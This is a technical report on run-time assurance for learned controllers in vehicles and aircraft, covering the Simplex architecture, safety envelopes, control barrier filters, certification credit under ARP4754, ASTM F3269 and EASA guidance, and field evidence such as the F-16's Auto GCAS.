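The driving record is much weaker evidence for situations that are rare in it. By the 3/n rule, 19 passes of a school bus without a collision rule out only a risk above roughly 15% per pass. The record also describes past software. The miles that IIHS studied ended in 2024, before the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus problem. Waymo has since recalled its software twice more. One recall was because cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The other was because, according to NHTSA, cars might drive at speed through closed motorway construction zones.

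A crash rate also leaves out harms that nobody records, such as making the van's driver brake at 2 m/s². A regulator could require companies to log how hard their cars make others brake, since the cars' sensors can measure it. The regulator would then need a limit for each situation, as in Regulation 157. Even for crashes, someone has to decide what rate is acceptable, and Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard.

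A readable objective can also reveal a problem before it appears on the road. If the merge planner with *b* equal to *a* had operated only in light traffic, it might have no incidents on record. An engineer who knew the two weights could still predict that it would cause dangerously hard braking in heavy traffic. To find the same problem in a network that copies drivers, the engineer would have to think of that situation and test it.

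## How do run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture work?

Run-time assurance reduces the need to test a learned network in every dangerous situation beforehand. Engineers specify what must never happen, such as hitting a stopped vehicle, and add a second system that monitors the car as it drives and overrides the network in time to prevent it. They can do this without knowing the network's objective.

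The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 paper.

### Using a program that nobody can verify

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is always correct, but cannot prove this for a faster one. They can still use the faster one safely if a small verified program allows it only to rearrange the items, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct however the fast program works.

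Checking a vehicle's commands is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Few specifications state exactly how hard a car should brake at a given moment. Sha's solution checks whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying out the command. The system rejects any command that might leave the vehicle unable to recover and accepts the rest, even if some are poor.

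In a Simplex system, an untrusted controller, such as a learned planner, drives most of the time. A trusted fallback, which might only brake, can take over and is simple enough for engineers to verify. A trusted monitor reads the sensors and applies the switching logic, the rule that determines which controller is in charge.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

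This reasoning applies whatever is inside the untrusted controller. Sha also applies it to a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose neural networks. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can retrain the untrusted controller without repeating the safety proof, but that they still need some confidence in the controller even with a monitor.

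### The safety envelope

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a wall to distinguish allowed states from safe states. A state is the set of quantities that determine what the car can do next, here its speed and its distance from the wall. The car is in an allowed state if it has not hit the wall, and in a safe state if it can also still avoid hitting it. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour, the car is in an allowed state but not a safe one, because no brakes can stop it in time.

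A safety envelope is a set of allowed states such that, if the fallback takes over in any of them, it keeps the system within the set from then on, and therefore safe.

The monitor cannot wait until the car reaches the edge of the envelope, because it checks only at intervals and switching takes time. Let T be the time between checks plus the switching delay, and let R(x, T) be every state the system could reach from its present state x within that time while the untrusted controller is in charge. The monitor leaves that controller in charge only if

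R(x, T) ⊆ E

which means that all of those states lie inside the envelope. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

This rule provably keeps the system inside the envelope, whatever the untrusted controller commands, as long as the system starts there with the fallback in charge. The monitor lets the untrusted controller continue only when every state the system can reach before the next possible switch is inside the envelope, so if the next check fails, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle.

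Engineers can estimate the reachable states in several ways. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common one, which is to shrink the envelope by the furthest the state could move in one time step and switch controllers as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the next state from the command that the untrusted controller has issued. This causes fewer unnecessary switches, but the monitor has to receive each command before the vehicle carries it out.

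They also need to find the envelope. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha used a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy and keeps falling while the fallback is in control. The states where this function is below a chosen level form an ellipsoid, a many-dimensional oval. If the whole ellipsoid fits inside the allowed states, it is a safety envelope, and standard software can find the largest one that fits.

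This calculation may be intractable for complicated vehicles. Instead, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the fallback from the current state as the vehicle moves, and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that such simulations become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

### A car approaching a stopped obstacle

For a car that only has to stop in time, the envelope can be written as a short formula. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. Its learned planner can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.3 seconds and takes another 0.1 seconds to switch to the fallback, so T is 0.4 seconds.

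In the worst case, the planner accelerates for all of that time. The car covers 20 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4², or about 8.2 metres, and reaches 20.8 m/s. The fallback then needs 20.8² / (2 × 6), or about 36.1 metres, to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the obstacle is less than about 44.2 metres away. In general, for speed v, acceleration p and braking q:

switching distance = v × T + ½ × p × T² + (v + p × T)² / (2 × q)

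This is the RSS distance formula with the front vehicle standing still and T as the response time.

The monitor has to switch early enough to allow for the 0.4 seconds before the fallback takes over. The fallback needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the monitor switched at that distance and the planner accelerated during the delay, the car would have only 25.2 metres left when the fallback took over and would hit the obstacle at 11.4 m/s, or about 41 km/h.

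A monitor that receives the planner's commands can wait longer before switching. If the planner has committed to braking at 1 m/s² for the next 0.4 seconds, the switching distance falls to 39.9 metres.

The same calculation works for the end of a slip road. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the merge planner must either have begun a safe merge or hand over to the fallback by the time the car is 44.2 metres from the end of the lane. Once the car is on the motorway, braking to a standstill may no longer be safe, so the engineers would need a different fallback with a different envelope.

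### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is only as good as its assumptions, and a fault in the trusted parts can break any of them.

The monitor needs correct sensor readings. Crenshaw (2008) notes in the dissertation *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* that an early Simplex system for balancing a pendulum could not have coped with a corrupt sensor. If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by five metres, the monitor switches when the true distance is 39.2 metres, and the car can hit the obstacle at almost 8 m/s. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from each reading, but they have to know how large it is.

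They also need a **bounded model of motion**. The 44.2 metres is calculated for a planner that cannot accelerate the car harder than 2 m/s² and an obstacle that stays still. On a steep downhill road, or if the obstacle rolls towards the car, the true set of reachable states is larger than the one the monitor checks.

The fallback, including the brakes and tyre grip it relies on, must work as the engineers assumed, and the switch to it must happen in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and fallback have to run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the untrusted controller, an operating system crash breaks the guarantee, because the original Simplex design covers only faults in that controller.

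The trusted parts therefore need **independence** from the untrusted one. A later version, System-Level Simplex, puts the monitor and fallback on a separate chip, as *S3A* (2012) describes. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) keep everything on one chip but divide it with a hypervisor, which gives each program its own protected share of the machine. The neural network runs under Linux on one side, while the monitor, fallback and safety-critical sensing run on the other. This protects the fallback from a crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side.

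Even an isolated monitor can contain mistakes. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn short descriptions of monitors into working code for experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built to prove that the code matches the description. The program uncovered several bugs in Copilot, which the developers have fixed. In one case, the sign of zero was 0 in the description but 1 in the code. Scott and colleagues stress that the proof covers verification only, so engineers still have to validate the monitor.

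### Giving control back

A car that has braked for a false alarm should not stay under the fallback controller for the rest of the journey. But returning control as soon as the switching condition allows it can make the ride unpleasant.

Suppose the monitor switches at 44.2 metres in the example above. About 1.1 seconds after braking begins, the car has slowed to 13.6 m/s and has 23.6 metres left. The switching distance at that speed is 22.9 metres, so the monitor returns control to the planner. If the planner accelerates again, the monitor soon has to switch back. This rapid alternation, called chatter, wears out equipment and annoys passengers.

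One way to prevent rapid switching between controllers is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the complex controller than for letting it keep control. In Crenshaw's example, a model car on a track must stay at least 0.5 metres from the wall under the simple controller, but must be at least 0.75 metres away before the complex one may drive. Another way is to make the simple controller keep control for a minimum period, called a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses a dwell time to let the vehicle settle before the planner takes over again.

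Returning control to the planner does not correct it, so it may repeat the same mistake. Neural Simplex, a 2020 variant for neural networks, retrains the network during operation to reduce the number of takeovers. The safety proof still holds because it does not depend on the network's weights. However, the UN ban on learning while driving would probably rule this out on public roads.

### When nobody can prove the fallback safe

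Neural Simplex and the original design both need a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Verifying one is easy for a car braking in a straight line but very hard for a group of aircraft whose paths cross. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each escape plan just before the vehicle might need it.

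The untrusted controller proposes a command. A backup planner, also untrusted, extends the command into a complete plan that ends somewhere safe. For the car, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.4 seconds and then brake to a standstill. The monitor simulates the plan. If the car would stay safe throughout, the monitor stores it and lets the car carry out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or arrives late, the car carries out the next step of the last plan that passed.

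The car therefore always has a checked plan available. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two planners produce, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejected every new plan would meet this condition, so they also prove when the monitor never interferes. This holds if the untrusted controller never issues a command that rules out a safe plan, and the backup planner and monitor always find and accept a safe plan when one exists.

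One test of black-box Simplex used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup planner used early versions of the neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, which engineers had designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no black-box Simplex, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the stored plans and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet.

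Black-box Simplex can alter flight paths less than the networks do on their own. Four aircraft using only the networks stayed at least 5,342 feet apart, much further than necessary. Black-box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart and follow straighter paths.

These results depend on an accurate model of the aircraft. If real aircraft turned more slowly than the model predicted, half a foot of spare separation would not be enough. The monitor can allow for such errors by calculating every state the vehicle might reach instead of a single path. For seven simulated robots with uncertain positions or movements, this calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

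### Making the smallest correction

A fallback that brakes at full force is excessive when the planner's commanded speed is slightly too high. A safety filter changes the planner's command only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing it.

The filter needs a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safety envelope and zero at its edge. For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to brake, or d − v²/(2q). It measures how much road the car has to spare. At the edge of the envelope, h must not fall any further. The control barrier condition extends this requirement to the inside by limiting how fast h may fall:

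dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When there is plenty of road to spare, h may fall quickly, but the rate at which it may fall approaches zero as h does. Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's.

At speed v and acceleration u, the distance to the obstacle shrinks by v each second and the braking distance grows by v × u / q. The condition therefore becomes:

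u ≤ q × (α × h / v − 1)

The table applies this limit to a car travelling at 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s² and α equal to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Road to spare (h) | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the planner commands acceleration at 50 metres, the filter makes the car brake gently. If the planner is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. The correction grows smoothly, but it can begin at 60 metres, whereas the Simplex monitor would not act until 44.2 metres. A larger α makes the filter act later and more abruptly. The table also assumes that the filter acts continuously, so a real filter would need an extra margin for delays, as the Simplex monitor does.

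Mehmood and colleagues warn that a filter may find no command that satisfies all its conditions. A simple switch avoids this problem. Suppose a second condition forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² because a van is following closely. When the obstacle is 40 metres away, the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more, so no command satisfies both conditions. Engineers have to rule out such conflicts in advance or decide which condition takes priority.

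Researchers disagree about how smoothly filters work in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say filters eliminate chatter, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among their drawbacks and prefers Simplex for vehicles with limited computing power.

### When the obstacle detector is wrong

In all these designs, the monitor needs the obstacle's position. On many automated cars, a neural network supplies it. If the network misses a parked lorry, the planner keeps going, and a monitor that relies on the same network does not intervene.

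Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own obstacle detector. The detector measures distances with lidar, a laser scanner, and groups points that are close together into objects using a conventional algorithm that engineers can analyse. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least k × x + c, where k and c depend on the scanner and its settings.

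That guarantee limits how fast the car can safely travel. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for c, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high only within 30 metres. At 20 m/s the switching distance is 44.2 metres, so the car is going too fast to guarantee that it can stop in time. It would have to slow to about 16 m/s, where the switching distance is 30 metres.

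The detector in Perception Simplex does not identify lanes, so the car may make an emergency stop for something parked beside its path. Synergistic Simplex, which Sha helped to develop, lets the safety system use the neural network's estimate of the lane markings. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane.

Using an unverified network's output in a safety system normally undermines the system's guarantee, but Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed function is independent of the one being monitored. Lane detection is independent of obstacle detection under their definition because neither uses the other's output. A program that cleans up the images before the network looks for obstacles is not independent, because a fault in it could disable both the network's detector and its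 backup.

In simulation, the researchers made the neural network miss an obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without a safety system and in none of the ten runs with either version of Simplex. When the missed obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished its route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven of ten with Synergistic Simplex. The researchers also tested a link in the other direction, in which the safety system sends the planner information about the missed obstacle. With this link and a different simulator and planner, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

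Ten runs are too few to establish a crash rate, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a van approaching from behind during a merge.

The independence condition is also open to question in the main simulation, where a single neural network produced both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, but glare could still cause errors in both. If both are wrong, neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex guarantees safety, and according to the researchers' own analysis, Synergistic Simplex can then be the riskier of the two.

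### The price of caution

Engineers choose cautious assumptions so that the guarantee will hold in bad conditions, but those assumptions also make the car switch to the backup controller earlier than it needs to in good conditions. The next table gives the switching distance at 20 m/s for weaker braking, with everything else unchanged.

| Braking the monitor assumes | Distance to stop from 20.8 m/s | Switching distance |
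|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (good grip) | 36.1 m | 44.2 m |
| 4 m/s² (a slippery wet road) | 54.1 m | 62.2 m |
| 2 m/s² (snow) | 108.2 m | 116.3 m |

If the monitor assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the road allows only 4, the car can hit the obstacle at 12 m/s. Always assuming 4 m/s² prevents that crash but causes needless takeovers on dry roads. For example, if the planner would start braking 55 metres from the obstacle, at a steady 4 m/s², the car would stop five metres short. A monitor that assumes 4 m/s² would take over at 62.2 metres, before the planner braked, while one that assumes 6 m/s² would never interfere.

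Needless takeovers can undermine safety too, because people switch off systems that annoy them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions.

Engineers can recover some of the lost distance by speeding up the monitor. If they cut the total delay from 0.4 to 0.1 seconds, the switching distance on a road with good grip falls from 44.2 to 36.0 metres. On snow it falls by a smaller proportion, from 116 to 104 metres, because nearly all of that distance is braking. They could also measure the road's grip and adjust the threshold to match, but the guarantee would then depend on an accurate measurement.

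## What certification credit does a run-time monitor earn, and how well have monitors worked?

A Simplex design can keep a car inside its safety envelope whatever the learned planner commands. Its developers could argue that if the monitor and fallback already prevent crashes, an authority should require less evidence about the planner. Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that such a design feature meets part of what the authority requires.

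### Moving the burden to the monitor

Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network to decide when an airliner's ground spoilers rise. Spoilers that rise during the approach could cause a catastrophe, so the network would need level A, which the draft standard for machine learning does not cover. The manufacturer could add an interlock, a separate device that keeps the spoilers locked down until both main wheels carry weight. A wrong command in flight would then raise the spoilers only if the interlock also failed.

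ARP4754, the aviation standard for developing whole systems, lets engineers take this into account. They identify the parts whose errors would have to combine to cause the failure, then choose one of two ways to assign assurance levels.

| Result if the parts fail together | One part carries the burden | Two parts share it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One at A, the rest at C or above | Two at B, the rest at C or above |
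| Hazardous | One at B, the rest at D or above | Two at C, the rest at D or above |
| Major | One at C, the rest possibly lower | Two at D, the rest possibly lower |

If the manufacturer builds the interlock to level A, the network can drop to level C but no lower, however good the interlock is. The network may need a higher level, because its level must match the worst effect its errors could have while the interlock works. For example, the interlock does not help if the network fails to raise the panels after landing. If engineers class the longer landing roll as hazardous, the network still needs level B, unless the manufacturer adds a conventional fallback that raises the panels. Engineers therefore have to make the case for a lower level separately for each hazard.

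The reduction also depends on the two parts being independent. They need different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement cannot cause both to fail, and developers must build them differently enough that the same error is unlikely to occur in both. For example, suppose the network wrongly commands the panels up once in 10,000 flight hours, and the interlock fails to block one in 100,000 of those commands. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in a billion hours. But if one in a thousand of the network's errors comes from a faulty wheel sensor that also disables the interlock, the rate is about one in ten million hours, a hundred times too high. EASA tells applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

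### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, describes how to build a run-time assurance system that could support such an argument. ASTM published it for drones in 2017 and broadened it in 2021. The system surrounds a complex function, which may be learned, with trusted parts. An input manager handles sensor data, a safety monitor checks for danger, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary.

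Developers must decide which hazards the system covers and set boundaries that leave enough room to recover. They must also build the trusted parts to the assurance level the safety assessment requires. F3269 does not set that level, so engineers determine it through a process such as the one in ARP4754. An authority must still decide how much credit the finished system earns.

The monitor needs the same scrutiny as any other critical software. Scott and colleagues illustrate NASA's Copilot tool with a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and switches the heating off above 21 °C. If the temperature jumps from a steady 20 °C to 24 °C, the average reaches 20.8 °C after one reading and 21.6 °C after two, so the monitor reacts one reading late. Their program can prove that the code calculates the average correctly, but engineers have to decide whether the delay is acceptable,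 and on an aircraft it might not be.

### Would EASA or the FAA accept the argument?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither authority has relaxed its requirements merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The American case is Collins's cruise-level network, which needed only level D from the start, so it is a poor test of whether a monitor can lower a high level. Showing that a component is part of a larger system is also a much weaker argument for relaxing requirements than showing that it cannot cause the hazard alone.

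EASA's 2024 concept paper allows applicants to use ARP4754 to assign levels down to the machine learning constituent, but not to reduce the level of anything inside it. The taxiway-sign system's twelve-image vote is inside the constituent, so developers could not use it to justify a lower level for the network. The spoiler interlock would be outside it, where the usual ARP4754 rules apply.

In Europe, an independent monitor would therefore probably let manufacturers use learned components in functions whose failure would be catastrophic, without waiting for guidance on levels A and B, as long as the learned part is assigned level C or below. This is an inference from how EASA's rules fit together, and EASA could reject it in a particular project. In the United States, an applicant would probably have to settle the point with the FAA in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues say only that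 run-time monitors are among the methods "being explored" as acceptable means of compliance.

EASA also gives developers credit for changing a system's architecture to make up for learning-assurance or explainability objectives that they can meet only in part. If they cannot fully explain a network's outputs, for example, they might add a monitor that limits what those outputs can do. They cannot use such changes to make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics.

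EASA gives the most credit when every output is checked. It says that AI tools organisations use in their work may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. Aircraft monitors rarely check that much. The interlock can detect whether the wheels carry weight, but not whether the network is raising the panels at the best moment.

### Flights with nobody in charge

EASA's proposed third concept paper covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. According to the summary in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a remote supervisor intervenes only if the system alerts them. When no person is involved, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in place of a human.

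Remote supervision depends on the alerts, because a supervisor who receives none has no reason to act. Replacing the supervisor entirely is harder, because engineers must give an oversight system some way to recognise each problem, whereas a pilot can notice an odd vibration or a strange response from another aircraft without a rule for it. EASA's requirement that the oversight system be independent resembles the Simplex principle, but emulating a human supervisor is a much broader task than keeping an aircraft inside a calculated envelope.

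The same summary describes credit for a *net safety benefit*, which does not depend on a monitor. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could cause by failing, but not the accidents it prevents. If a learned alert would prevent nine runway accidents in ten million flights and cause one through its errors, a conventional assessment would count only the one it caused.

EASA proposes to let a system with a demonstrated benefit drop by one assurance level. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a fixed minimum, and an EASA governance board would judge each case. Dropping from level B to C would bring a component within the limit in the 2024 paper, if EASA keeps that limit and lets applicants count the reduction towards it. Developers would need good evidence of the benefit, which is hard to get before a system enters service.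 According to the summary, EASA would allow "shadow operations" to gather data from real conditions.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best operational evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against human error and has been used by the US Air Force on F-16s since 2014. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become so absorbed in a target that they fly into the ground. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

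A simplified calculation shows roughly how much height the system needs. Suppose an inverted F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s. If it takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright, it loses about 265 metres in that time. It then pulls up at roughly 4 g, after allowing for gravity, and loses another 470 metres before levelling out. The system would have to act at about 735 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in position and terrain height.

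Acting much earlier would be safer in this dive but would interrupt pilots who were about to pull up themselves, so the designers accepted a late, violent recovery. The system also has limits that a change in timing cannot fix. It cannot avoid another aircraft, or a new mast missing from its map, and it can compare the aircraft's path with the wrong terrain if the navigation system gives the wrong position. Recovery is impossible below a certain height or speed.

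The Air Force has credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. These rescues are strong evidence that a monitor can work on a real aircraft when the pilot would probably have died without it, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if it had never failed when needed, ten successes would rule out only a failure probability above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The Air Force also added the system as extra protection for trained pilots, whereas a manufacturer that uses a monitor to justify doing less work on a network relies on the monitor far more heavily.

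### Taxiing with a learned camera system

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer and colleagues, 2020) describes an aircraft taxiing demonstration in which Collins and Boeing tried run-time assurance on a learned component. Boeing's neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline and which way it is pointing. Collins surrounded the network with several different monitors, basing the architecture on the 2017 edition of F3269, and used formal methods to generate critical trusted parts. The design kept the aircraft safe when the network had defects.

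An independent position sensor can be too imprecise to replace the network for steering but still precise enough for a monitor. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 m/s and drifting 5 degrees off course towards the runway edge. If braking starts after half a second and slows the aircraft at 2 m/s², it travels 30 metres before stopping, including 2.6 metres sideways. With a position sensor that may be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to brake when the wheels appear to be 4.6 metres from the edge. On a runway 45 metres wide, an aircraft on the centreline has around 20 metres to spare on each side, so the monitor can keep it on the runway with this sensor, although steering by the same sensor would make the aircraft wander.

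The demonstration is good evidence that engineers can build the F3269 design around a learned component. An authority would need more to grant credit, including failure rates for the monitors and evidence that the same conditions do not disable both the camera and the sensors that check it.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on physical hardware in 2025. In one experiment, a small neural network balanced a rod upright on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds, with 0 for perfect balance and 1 for the edge of the safety envelope. It switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when the index fell below 0.1. After a strong push, the network began to lose control, the fallback steadied the rod, and the network resumed control.

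The researchers left out the look-ahead that the Simplex safety proof depends on, because computing time was short and their envelope was cautious, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. They also sampled states at the edge of the envelope while varying the pendulum model by 5%. The fallback recovered from every state they sampled, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. Omitting the look-ahead is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a certification authority would want it restored.

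The second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor. A network trained by reinforcement learning drove it, and the monitor relied on a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited it to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the speeds the network commanded, as a cyberattack might. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

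The researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s. The protection at the sides therefore depended on a speed limit in the untrusted network, which the simulated attack removed. The rover hit nothing, but an assessor who gave credit for the monitor would have to notice this dependence.

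Needless interventions also make a monitor less useful. In simulated driving tests by Bansal and colleagues, when the missed obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car without a monitor finished all ten runs, in about 10.5 seconds each. With either monitor it finished fewer, and those runs took about 15 seconds each. The researchers produced the misses by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the tests measure how well the monitor responds to a missed obstacle, but not how often the network would miss one.

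### Monitors that are themselves learned

EASA expects developers to detect inputs outside the conditions a component was designed for and to ensure the system stays safe when they occur. This can be simple for a few numerical sensors, since a monitor can check a distance or a speed against a written limit. For camera images, which have no such limit, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether an input resembles the training data and is often itself learned.

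Such detectors can work well and still be too unreliable for a critical function. Liang, Li and Srikant tested one in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object, then showed it photographs from a different collection. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for an earlier method.

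That is a large improvement, but the detector also rejects 5% of familiar images. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. Engineers could require several alarms in a row before the system acts, but this would delay the response and would help less if the same glare or dirt affected every image.

Measured rates may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how probable an image was. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. A monitor that relied on those probabilities would have accepted the house numbers as familiar.

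A detector can also miss errors on familiar inputs. If a network misreads an ordinary photograph of a taxiway, a detector that correctly recognises the photograph as familiar will raise no alarm. Developers can still use such a detector as an additional check. But EASA currently caps learned detectors at level C, as it does the network, so a learned detector could not be the level A part that justifies a lower level for the network.

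## What can a run-time monitor say about a learned goal?

A run-time monitor checks only the limits its engineers wrote down, using quantities the vehicle can measure. This is true even of a monitor with no learned parts, built to the highest assurance level. Such a limit is a safety property, a condition that must hold at every moment. An objective ranks the behaviours that satisfy the limit, but the monitor never uses that ranking. Zheng and colleagues build this restriction into their proposal by calling for independent checks on learned parts wherever engineers can formally specify what is correct.

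Suppose a car is about to merge at 80 km/h, 32 metres ahead of a van travelling at 100 km/h, and a monitor based on Regulation 157 blocks any merge that leaves the van less than 30 metres behind. Pulling out would force the van's driver to brake at about 2 m/s² to stay one second back, while waiting would delay the car by four seconds. As in the original merge example, a planner with *b* equal to 3*a* waits and one with *b* equal to *a* pulls out. Over 1,000 such merges, the monitor never intervenes in either car, even though the second planner makes 1,000 drivers brake and the first makes none.

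Collecting more data from the monitor would not help an assessor to tell the planners apart. By Bayes' rule, the evidence changes the odds between them by this factor:

P(no overrides | yielding planner) / P(no overrides | pushy planner)

Both probabilities are 1 in this traffic, so the factor is 1 however many merges the assessor counts. Human drivers differ in the same way. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that they range from aggressive to cautious but share speed limits and lane boundaries. It therefore estimates one set of constraints for all drivers and separate reward weights for each group.

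Tightening the monitor's braking limit to 1 m/s² would prevent the pushy merge, but it would also prevent the same merge when the slip road is about to end and the car would otherwise have to stop. To prevent only the first, engineers would have to make the limit depend on how much the car loses by waiting, which would mean writing down the trade-off between *a* and *b* after all.

### When the objective would hardly matter

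A defender of monitors can accept all this and still argue that it does little harm. If engineers can describe every serious harm as a set of states to avoid, and a filter keeps the car out of those states, a mistaken objective affects only the quality of the service. The car might drive slowly or rudely, but it would not injure anyone.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give this argument a mathematical basis. They define the failure set as

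F = { s : g(s) < 0 }

where g(s) is the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle minus the minimum allowed. A perfect filter keeps the system within the largest set of states from which it can avoid F forever. It replaces any action that could take the system out of that set and leaves every other action unchanged.

As in a Simplex design, the system then stays safe whatever the policy proposes, even during training or with a badly estimated reward. Oh and colleagues also prove that a policy that collects the most reward with the filter in place does as well as the best safe policy. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so all of them remain available, and it makes every unsafe policy safe.

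Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive in circles inside a wall. One filter accepted an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards. It prevented every safety violation during training, and the resulting policies scored at least as well as those trained without a filter. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. The researchers estimated safety with a neural network because the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, and a merge among several vehicles easily involves more.

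The argument is convincing for collisions, where engineers can specify the failure set and calculate a good fallback. But it assumes that they can include every other serious harm in the failure set too.

### Harms that are hard to write as a state

Making one van brake at 2 m/s² matters little, but if a whole fleet merges this way at a busy junction, the braking could spread backwards and cause a jam. Engineers can add a running total to the state, such as how much braking a car has imposed in the past hour, and cap it. But each car can measure only its own total, and the jam depends on the totals of all the cars.

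A budget also cannot replace a limit on individual merges. A planner allowed to impose an average of 0.5 m/s² of braking per merge could comply by making one driver in twenty brake at 10 m/s² and the rest not at all. Oh and colleagues raise the same objection to training methods that limit only the expected total cost, because such methods still permit rare catastrophes.

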